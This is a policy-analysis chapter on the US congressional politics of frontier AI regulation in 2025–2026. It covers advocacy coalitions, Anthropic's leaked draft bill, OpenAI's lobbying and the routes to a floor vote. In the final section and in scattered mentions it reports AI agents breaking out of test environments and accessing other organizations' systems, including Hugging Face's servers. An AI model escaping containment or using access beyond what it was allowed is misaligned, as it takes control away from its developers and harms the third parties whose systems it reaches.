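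Different parts of the coalition claimed credit for the victory. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie credited a bipartisan alliance of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, which MacKenzie's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had helped organize. In *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025), the religious-conservative outlet The Washington Stand credited Republicans. Leaders dropped the provision without a recorded vote on it, so outsiders cannot easily tell whose objections mattered most.

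The coalition had protected the state laws only from Congress. Nine days after Scalise's announcement, Trump signed his executive order against those laws, and the order's opponents had to turn to courts and state capitals.

### The letter of September 16, 2026

By September 2026, the question had changed from whether Congress would block state AI laws to what it would replace them with. Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that report, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer.

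The signers set out three minimum demands in the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026):

1. The government, not AI companies, must set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent evaluators must examine advanced models and their development, and these audits must be mandatory.
3. Federal law must be a floor, so that states can add stricter rules.

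An aide could check a bill against the third demand in a few minutes, but the first two leave more room for argument. The signers did not specify which agency should write the standards, which models the standards should cover or who should pay the auditors. Those omissions made it easier to gather signatures but left Senate negotiators to settle all three points.

About eight of the 20 organizations work mainly on AI, including Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Common Sense Media, Design It For Us and the Institute for Family Studies focus on children or families. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the Tech Oversight Project speak for consumers or monitor technology companies. Most of the others work on government reform or progressive economic policy, and one, CommonDefense.us, is a progressive veterans' organization. Three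 signers have "Action" in their names, which usually means they are the 501(c)(4) arm of a nonprofit.

The individuals were Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's frontier AI law, and four people who work on AI or its risks, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

Several blocs from the moratorium fight are missing from the list of signers: unions, church bodies, creators' groups, associations of state officials, traditional civil-rights organizations and conservative national security groups. The Institute for Family Studies is the only signer with a clearly conservative following, although the Alliance for Secure AI has some connections on the right through Steinhauser. A Republican senator would see few organizations on the list that Republican voters know.

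Groups that did not sign may not have refused. The organizers may not have asked them, or a large union may have needed more time to approve the text. Some of the missing blocs had already signed stronger demands. In March 2026 the labor federation AFL-CIO, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders were among more than 40 organizations that signed a declaration calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026). Part of the reason may be that a ban is easier to explain to union members or a congregation than an audit requirement.

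Populist conservatives had separately made a request close to the first one in the September letter, when their May letter urged Trump to require testing. Bannon, Steinhauser and the activist Amy Kremer signed it, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Separate letters can suit both sides, since Bannon and a progressive group would each lose some supporters by endorsing the other. But a senator who receives only one letter may not realize how broad the support is, so somebody should show senators both.

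The wording of the September letter is more surprising than the list of signers. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies all signed a statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The child-safety groups accepted a letter whose minimum demands left out new rules for chatbots, which were mentioned only briefly near the end. A year earlier, many of these organizations had talked mostly about harms to children and consumers. The incidents in the summer before the letter, in which AI models escaped their developers' control, probably explain the change. Signing a letter takes few resources, though, and does not show that these groups would spend money or staff time on frontier AI.

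### Do diverse coalitions do better?

Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, examined 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. The nonprofit Maplight had recorded which organizations publicly supported or opposed each bill and assigned each organization to one of about 430 industries and causes. Lorenz counted the different industries and causes on each side, so three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three.

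Lorenz then examined how these counts related to whether a committee marked up or approved the bill, controlling for other likely influences, including the sponsor's party and committee seat and the number of cosponsors. The table compares bills one standard deviation below the average on each measure with bills one standard deviation above it.

| Supporters' advantage over opponents | Size of the difference | Change in the chance of committee action |
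|---|---|---|
| Number of different interests | About 18 interests | 9.3 percentage points higher |
| Number of organizations | About 43 organizations | 10.8 percentage points lower |
| Campaign contributions from those interests | About $77 million | No statistically clear change |

These results suggest that it matters which interest a bill's next supporter comes from, not that backers should turn supporters away. When a bill already has more supporters than opponents, under Lorenz's estimates, another organization from an interest already among the supporters lowers the odds of committee action by about 1 percent, while one from a new interest raises them by about 2 percent. Both effects are small, so a single endorsement rarely decides whether a committee acts.

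Lorenz explains the pattern in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. Committee chairs have little time and prefer to spend it on bills that can pass. A coalition drawn from many industries and causes has ties to many members' districts, so its support suggests that a bill can survive later votes. The association was stronger under divided government because a bill then has to satisfy a wider range of people. Divided government returns in January 2027.

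Lorenz's study cannot prove that diversity caused committees to act. Groups may join bills they already expect to advance, and a moderate bill may appeal both to a wide range of groups and to the committee chair. Maplight also concentrated on newsworthy bills, and committees approved about 21 percent of the bills in its data, compared with 7 percent of all bills. Many bills that receive a markup never become law.

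*Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern outside Congress, in 1,914 climate bills in the California Assembly from 2001 to 2020. Bills were more likely to get through committee when a more diverse set of organizations wrote letters of support, especially when established groups did little or no lobbying on them. That is encouraging for small organizations, which can afford a letter more easily than a lobbyist. But California committee staff list every letter writer in an official analysis of the bill. Congress has no such routine, so signers have to make sure aides see their letter.

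Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied joint comments on nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organizations, but not from coalitions that were merely bipartisan. Party balance may matter more in Congress, where a bill needs votes from both sides. Still, Dwidar's result suggests that recruiting one conservative group and one liberal group is not enough to make a coalition broad.

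The research applies to both sides of the AI debate. Support from a nurses' union or an insurers' association would probably help a frontier AI bill more than support from another AI safety group. A campaign for uniform national rules likewise gains little from another technology trade association, and should look for hospitals, farmers or small manufacturers that would benefit from such rules.

### Where coalitions split

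Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, welcomed the broad opposition to the moratorium but saw that agreeing on what to support was harder. "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want," she said in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era*.

Paxton and Senator Bernie Sanders both opposed the moratorium. Paxton wants Texas to regulate lightly and would accept a limited federal law on national security and interstate commerce. Sanders later proposed a halt to new data centers and a ban on superintelligence. They could oppose the moratorium for their own reasons without compromising, because defeating it left existing law in place. To pass a bill together, they would have to agree on whom it covers, what it requires and who enforces it.

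The reaction to Obernolte and Trahan's bills followed this pattern. The Washington Examiner reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all found reasons to oppose the June 2026 draft. A narrower set of organizations praised the July bill. Those quoted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office were mostly think tanks and groups that specialize in AI, and none were unions.

Partners also disagree about which dangers matter. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that people worried about AI have "two big buckets" of concerns, immediate harms and long-term threats to humanity. Some critics of AI companies accept only the first. Roger McNamee, a technology investor turned industry critic, said that AI could threaten human existence only by causing mass unemployment and a revolution.

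This disagreement nearly mattered in 2025. Blackburn accepted the moratorium when she thought it would spare laws on children and artists, and changed her mind only when she learned that it might not. Transformer therefore called the outcome a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and speculated that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would have passed. That fits Blackburn's behavior, since a better-drafted exemption could have satisfied her while leaving states unable to regulate frontier models.

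AI safety groups can abandon their partners too. The June 2026 draft offered them federal audits and incident reporting, but its preemption clause might have displaced state laws on chatbots and children. Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk, thought it made no political sense to override popular child-safety laws in a bill that did nothing for children. Coalition members can reduce this temptation by promising each other that child-safety groups will not accept an exemption that covers only children, and that AI safety groups will not accept a frontier bill that overrides protections for children.

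The hardest disagreement is often over a bill that is better than nothing but has a serious flaw. Some groups would support it and ask for amendments, while others would try to defeat it. Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written, but he urged critics to help fix it or offer a serious alternative. He argued that without a statute, the executive branch would keep handling dangerous models with improvised orders, as it did with Fable 5. He predicted that narrower preemption would lead most AI safety groups, and many child-safety advocates, to support the bill or at least stop opposing it. His prediction partly came true after the July revision narrowed preemption. Encode AI became more favorable to the bill, and Nat Purser of AVERI, who had had concerns about the June draft, praised the change in a statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

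Groups that would rather defeat a flawed bill also have a good argument. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so a weak federal law that limits the states could last for years. Opposition can also improve a bill, as long as the sponsors believe the opposition might end.

In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026), who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, proposed that Congress pass the oversight measures that have broad support without waiting to resolve the dispute over state laws. That would keep most of the moratorium's opponents together. But it would leave out the main thing Obernolte and the industry wanted from a deal, and a bill without their support would have trouble reaching 60 votes in the Senate.

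A coalition can survive these disagreements if its members agree only on minimum terms, as the September signers did, and leave each group free to support or oppose any bill that meets them. A group that dislikes a bill can then give the sponsor a list of amendments and say it will oppose the bill without them. It should ask only for changes that would win its support. If the sponsor makes them and the group still opposes the bill, the next sponsor will have little reason to negotiate with it.

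## Dealing with AI companies as co-authors, allies and opponents

AI companies would carry most of the duties in a frontier AI bill, and they know more than anyone about how those duties would work in practice. Rules written without their advice can have unintended effects. The Fable 5 directive, for example, applied only to foreign users but shut out Americans too. A call to Anthropic's engineers would probably have exposed the problem beforehand.

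Developers also have information that a drafter can't easily get elsewhere. They know how often a model leaves its test environment and how long their staff need to work out what it did, which helps a drafter choose between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline. Their support can bring votes too, because a senator who worries about losing to China will more readily accept a rule if an American developer says it can comply.

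But the company decides which facts to share, and it will stress the ones that favor a lighter rule. A drafter can put the same question to two competitors in writing, since one may admit that a test the other called impossible takes a week. Former employees and CAISI's evaluators can check the answers.

Concessions to a company may also win a bill little support. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. The sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, accepted several of them, including one that dropped a proposed state agency. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. OpenAI still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A sponsor should ask what a company will say in public before changing the text to suit it.

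### How companies take part

| Method | Example | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Private comments on a draft | A company's edits to a discussion draft | Usually nothing |
| The company's own bill text | Anthropic's 2026 draft | Nothing, unless someone leaks or publishes it |
| Endorsement | OpenAI's support for parts of the FRONTIER Act | The statement, though it may not cover the whole bill |
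| Lobbying | Meetings with members and aides | Quarterly spending and the bills discussed, but not the position taken |
| Campaign money | Donations to a super PAC | Donors and spending, though allied nonprofits can often keep donors private |

The methods that most directly affect a bill's wording are the hardest to see. A lobbying report can show that a company discussed the FRONTIER Act, but not that it asked to have a particular paragraph removed.

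### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for regulating advanced AI. The company wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with penalties tied to a developer's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also said state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its proposal, Quartz (2026) reported.

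Anthropic then turned the framework into bill text and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarized the draft's main provisions, and AI safety advocates objected to three of them.

The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

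But *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The rule on payment would not prevent this, because a developer could pay a fixed fee whatever the result and then hire a different evaluator the next year if it disliked the report. The FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose and pay their verifiers, but the government could revoke a lenient verifier's license.

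Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, so the expert assessment that the draft requires would carry no special weight in court, where it matters most.

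The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that anyway, because it would be the government's whole case. But a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had left it out on purpose, and adding a clause would prevent that argument.

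The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model first and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft would keep the model in use until a judge ruled. A mistaken suspension could cost a developer weeks of revenue, but waiting for a ruling could leave the public exposed to a dangerous model.

After the Fable 5 directive, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, compared the proposal to existing procedures for urgent workplace dangers. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that workplace safety law lets officials obtain a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, and that the comparison understated the danger because losing control of an advanced AI system might be irreversible. A compromise would let the Secretary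 act at once but require a judge to review the evidence within days.

Anthropic's draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including California's SB 53. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July does much the same, but Anthropic's draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under current law.

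The limits on states are more serious because the federal rules would be hard to change. The Commerce Department would have no power to define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the law. The draft met only one of the three demands that advocacy groups sent the Senate in September, which was mandatory outside evaluation. It lacked the other two, government safety standards and a federal floor.

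Hashim did say the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. The draft had good provisions on companies' security, and it addressed models that escape containment and the risks of AI that automates AI research. Sponsors could borrow those sections without accepting the rest.

Cimino answered the critics within days. He said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. The new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended court review but agreed the bar should not be so high that the government could never use the power. He said the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

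He also said that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That seems to conflict with Stanciuc's report that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. The revised text should state which existing powers remain in force.

On December 7 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had requested the text, that his team had gone beyond its intended task by producing a complete document, and that he had not read it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reported that he thought the preemption wording was too broad. His account makes a deliberate retreat from the June framework less likely, but an aide who received the draft could reasonably have treated it as the company's position. If Politico had not published the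 draft, its wording might have gone into a bill without these corrections.

### OpenAI's campaign for a federal law

OpenAI's public position on regulation has changed more than once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a federal licensing agency for powerful models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the leading AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to promoting growth and competition with China. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

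In July 2026 Sam Altman met lawmakers again and told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). On September 9 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations of models before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Euronews called the change a U-turn in *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026).

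Less than a week later, Chris Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed such a federal requirement. Sponsors can cite the statement against anyone who claims the industry could not accept audits. They should also ask OpenAI which parts of the bill it does not support.

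The escape of an OpenAI model in July probably contributed to the change, but the company was worried about politics before then. In a May interview with Axios (2026), Lehane said he feared that bad politics could crush AI companies if they did not share the wealth they created. A company can also support a law that seems likely to pass anyway in order to influence it.

OpenAI cares a great deal about the form of the law. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. The Senate bill under discussion at the time would have overridden state AI laws.

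OpenAI has promised to support state bills until Congress acts. Its policy agenda favors states that "align around common frameworks", and OpenAI lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. When Massachusetts legislators considered different language, OpenAI objected and suggested a requirement like one in an Illinois bill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic supported the Massachusetts bill alongside Encode. OpenAI's choices are fairly consistent if its main goal is one set of rules, whether Congress writes them or the states copy each other.

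### Other companies

Companies' positions often depend on who bears a bill's costs. In 2025 the GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, opposed it, while Microsoft, a major buyer, supported it. Congress left the provision out of that year's defense bill. Because the buyer and the seller had opposite interests, a drafter would have learned little by asking for a single industry view.

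Google and Meta both belong to CCIA, a trade group. Such groups let members share the work of opposing state laws without each defending the position in public. An aide should therefore ask a company directly whether it agrees with its association. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia may each accept a duty that the association opposes. An aide can start with outside audits when talking to Google, Meta and Nvidia, which promised them in the September accord. Microsoft did not sign that promise.

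Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, wants Congress to override state rules on building models. It argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave development largely unregulated. This would spare start-ups a lot of paperwork, but it would do little about a model that causes harm before its developer releases it, as the OpenAI model did in July.

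### Lobbying and election money

Federal disclosure filings show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic spent $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, but it also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and competition, so the total greatly overstates its spending on AI bills. The filings leave out most advertising, grants to think tanks and the cost of policy research, so they understate how much the companies spend on influence overall.

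Campaign money can affect who gets elected to Congress. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Leading the Future, the best-known AI super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main backers. It supports candidates who favor national AI rules over differing state laws. Meta set up separate groups to spend on state elections.

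Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026, so AI money went to both sides of the 2026 campaign. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the September letter to the Senate. Aides who ask how companies fund their allies should therefore ask safety groups too.

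A super PAC's record of wins is a poor measure of its influence, because the PAC can back safe incumbents and win nearly every race. Close primaries in which the two networks backed different candidates are more informative. Even in those races, many of the ads may not have mentioned AI, so a victory does not show what voters thought of AI regulation. The spending may matter most to members who are never targeted, since a representative who has seen a colleague face millions of dollars in attack ads may decide not to cosponsor a bill.

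### Who writes the rules

Critics of company-backed bills often argue that AI companies are writing their own rules. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, has made this charge. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules or the agency meant to restrain it.

The charge can mean either that the rules are too weak or that they are too strict. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, argued that a regulated company tends to set standards it can meet. A weak law can also block a stronger one, which was Hashim's main fear about Anthropic's draft. Strict rules can favor large companies, which can afford to comply when their smaller rivals can't. One bill can contain clauses with each problem, so a critic should identify the clause. Adding tougher audits would strengthen a weak bill but make it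 harder for smaller companies to afford compliance.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows how hard it can be to judge a company's motives. The law made mandatory several practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed, so they had to change little to comply. That fits the theory that companies endorse rules they already meet. But Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Suppose a safety test delays each new model by a month. If only one developer runs the test, it may lose customers to rivals that skip it. A law requiring every developer to run the test removes that disadvantage, so a company can sincerely want the law and also profit from it.

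The argument applies only to competitors that the law covers, so it does less to reassure companies worried about Chinese developers. It also gives a company no reason to support a rule stricter than the one it wants to follow.

The events of 2026 don't suggest that companies can pass whatever they write. Anthropic's draft drew so much criticism that the company promised to change it. When Amodei again publicly asked for federal rules on all frontier developers, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a "chilly reception" outside the company. But stopping a bill is much easier than passing one, and companies that prefer no law rarely need to write anything, so industry influence may be strongest on bills that never reach a markup.

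### Small developers and open models

The case against burdening small developers does not depend on anyone's motives. An audit that costs $2 million a year would take 10 percent of a $20 million budget but 0.01 percent of a $20 billion one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes.

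Size thresholds address much of this objection. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The Next Web estimated that it would cover about five companies. The framework's computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but the revenue and spending thresholds would exclude almost every start-up. Because either amount is enough, the framework would also cover a lab that spends $3 billion on AI research and sells nothing, which the FRONTIER Act mostly does not cover.

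Thresholds help open models less. Anyone can download and run these models, and the developer can't recall the copies, see how people use them or switch them off. A bill that required developers to keep the ability to shut down a model would therefore in effect ban them from releasing it openly, even if the bill never mentioned open models. Some supporters of regulation would accept such a ban for the most dangerous models. They should state this ban in the bill and specify how dangerous a model must be for it to apply, so that researchers who rely on weaker open models know they can keep using them.

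### Testing company-backed text

An aide with an hour to review a bill can learn more from its procedures than from knowing which company supports it. The table compares Anthropic's October draft with the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, on five questions.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials tighten the safety requirements without a new law? | No | Partly; they can set minimum requirements for safety frameworks but can't lower the computing threshold |
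| Who can remove a lenient evaluator? | Nobody, since evaluators need no license | The Under Secretary, by revoking its license |
| Who must act first in an emergency? | The government must persuade a judge | The Secretary can suspend the model, and the developer can then contest the order |
| Which state powers would end? | Frontier rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents, and the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
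| Would it cover a lab with large spending and no sales? | Yes, if it keeps the June framework's test | Yes, but with few duties |

Comparing the text with the company's public proposals also helps. Anthropic's June framework would have let governments block a model that posed a "significant" risk of catastrophe, while the October draft required the risk to be imminent. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon next year might meet the first standard but not the second. An aide who noticed the difference could have asked the company to explain it or restored the June wording.

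## Getting an introduced bill to a vote

A bill with sponsors, a coalition and even some AI companies behind it can still sit in committee until the Congress ends. To get a vote, its supporters have to persuade whoever controls a committee, a chamber's schedule or a larger bill it could be added to. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | What it needs | Who can block it | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
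| Committee markup | A chair willing to schedule it and a majority of the committee | The chair | A detailed bill that still needs amendments |
| Floor vote granted by leaders | Time on the schedule; a majority or two-thirds in the House, usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate | The Speaker or the Senate majority leader; 41 senators | A party priority, or a bill with wide support |
| Unanimous consent in the Senate | No objection | Any senator | A narrow bill that nobody wants to oppose in public |
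| Attachment to a must-pass bill | Agreement among the leaders who negotiate the final text | Those leaders, and usually the chair of the committee responsible for the subject | Short, finished text, especially late in a Congress |

Most sponsors should try for a markup first, because members can fix mistakes there and a bipartisan committee vote helps persuade the leadership. But the chair decides which bills have enough support for one. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Politico in June 2026 that his next AI markup was for legislation with "a real chance of passing into law", according to IAPP. Stan reported that Cruz canceled it before the August recess and said he wanted to focus on child safety. Committee approval also doesn't guarantee a floor vote. In 2024, the committee approved an AI bill by John Thune, now the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota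 Democrat, but the full Senate never voted on it.

House members can get around the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote on a bill if 218 of them sign. The bill must normally have been in committee for 30 legislative days first, which excludes days when the House is in recess. Most petitions fail because members of the majority who sign are defying their own leaders, but they sometimes succeed. In November 2025, a petition signed by every House Democrat and four Republicans forced a vote on releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

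A senator may ask for unanimous consent without expecting to get it. An opponent then has to object in person and usually gives a reason, so the sponsor learns what to change in the bill or whom to blame for blocking it.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The sponsors of the TAKE IT DOWN Act tried all four routes in eleven months. Cruz and Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent that December. Congressional leaders then put it in a year-end government funding package. President-elect Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package for reasons unrelated to the act, and Congress passed a shorter version without it.

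The sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent within a month. In April the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 49–1, and the full House passed it 409–2 under suspension of the rules. Trump signed it on May 19.

The act's criminal penalties and 48-hour removal rule cover only nude or sexual images published without the subject's consent, whether real or AI-generated (The Texas Tribune, 2025). It puts no duties on the companies that develop AI models.

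María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, led the bill in the House. More than 100 organizations endorsed it, including victims' groups, police organizations and technology companies such as Meta and Google. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, told lawmakers that a classmate had made fake nude pictures of her and that her family had spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill at the Capitol in March 2025, and the president asked for it in a speech to Congress the next day.

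Digital-rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to the removal rules. They expected platforms to delete lawful images too, because the act penalizes platforms for removing too little but not for removing too much. It also doesn't punish false reports or require platforms to offer an appeal. The groups worried that the FTC would enforce the act selectively, and Trump gave them some reason to when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make publishing nonconsensual intimate images a federal crime, also opposed the removal provision.

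The House considered the bill under suspension of the rules, which doesn't allow floor amendments, so the sponsors never had to defend those provisions against any. Thomas Massie, one of the two members who voted no, warned that the bill was open to abuse, but few of his colleagues wanted to explain a vote against a bill that protected teenagers from fake nude pictures.

Supporters of a frontier AI bill can learn from the second attempt, when the sponsors could move quickly in the new Congress because they already had text that had passed the Senate. Cruz and Klobuchar also became two of the three main Senate negotiators on frontier AI in 2026, so a lack of experience working together did not hold them back.

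Most of the act's other advantages would be hard to reproduce in a frontier AI bill. Almost nobody defends the conduct the act punishes, and nearly every state had already outlawed some form of it. The large platforms already removed such images under their own policies, so endorsing the bill required little change from them. The act created no new agency and did not displace state laws. A frontier AI bill mostly concerns disasters that have not happened yet, imposes new costs on developers, and immediately raises the question of whether to displace state laws. A short bill requiring developers to report dangerous incidents would most resemble the act, although the sponsors would still have to choose an agency to receive the reports.

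### Three weeks in September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic also reported that its agents had escaped testing environments and accessed other organizations' systems (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). In the second week of September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned, partly because people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

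The resignation probably sped up the negotiations between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar over a bill more than it caused them, though LaCasse (2026) relayed reports that it was the main motive for the bill. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on the one Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in 2024, and Cruz had been planning an AI markup since June.

**September 9–11.** *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said the three senators' bill was the only one with a chance before 2027 and might appear within a week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had raised concerns on X by then, and Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) predicted "a rocky road ahead". Cantwell had given the negotiators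 feedback but was not one of them.

**September 12–14.** Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. AI-related stocks fell worldwide the following Monday. That day, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) described the main idea in the talks, a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that they were doing so and send government auditors to test their products.

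The negotiators were also considering letting companies go to federal court if the government blocked a model, and limiting the bill's override of state laws to certain risks.

A duty of care would spare Congress from listing every precaution in advance. But a developer needs to know what counts as "reasonable" before it trains a model, and Rozen could not determine how the bill would define the word. If the senators left it undefined, judges would have to define it case by case, possibly after an accident.

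The bill's scope was uncertain too. Cruz described it on X as dealing with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". A bill limited to those threats would not have covered the July escape, which was a cyberattack by agents outside their developer's control.

On September 15, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their year-old bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. They wrote in their letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their bill had published text and a sponsor from each party, and the Thune talks had not yet produced either. But Thune controlled the Senate schedule and preferred his own bill, so he had little reason to give floor time to a competing one.

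Prospects were no better in the House. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Johnson to delay the coming six-week recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson had signaled that the House would not act before the recess.

On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring AI systems to have a "kill switch". Companies would control the switch under his bill, while a House bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would also let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that he did not know whether anyone would object. He thought a larger AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably during the lame duck session too. His plan had not produced a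 law by December, when kill switch bills were still in committee.

Bernie Sanders held a briefing with AI researchers the same day. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill to ban superintelligence that month. The bill had no realistic chance of a vote in a Republican Congress, but it gave progressives a much stricter proposal to compare with what the Senate was negotiating.

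*Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the Associated Press's finding that members of both parties expected none of these bills to advance. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished work on the budget and election security and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

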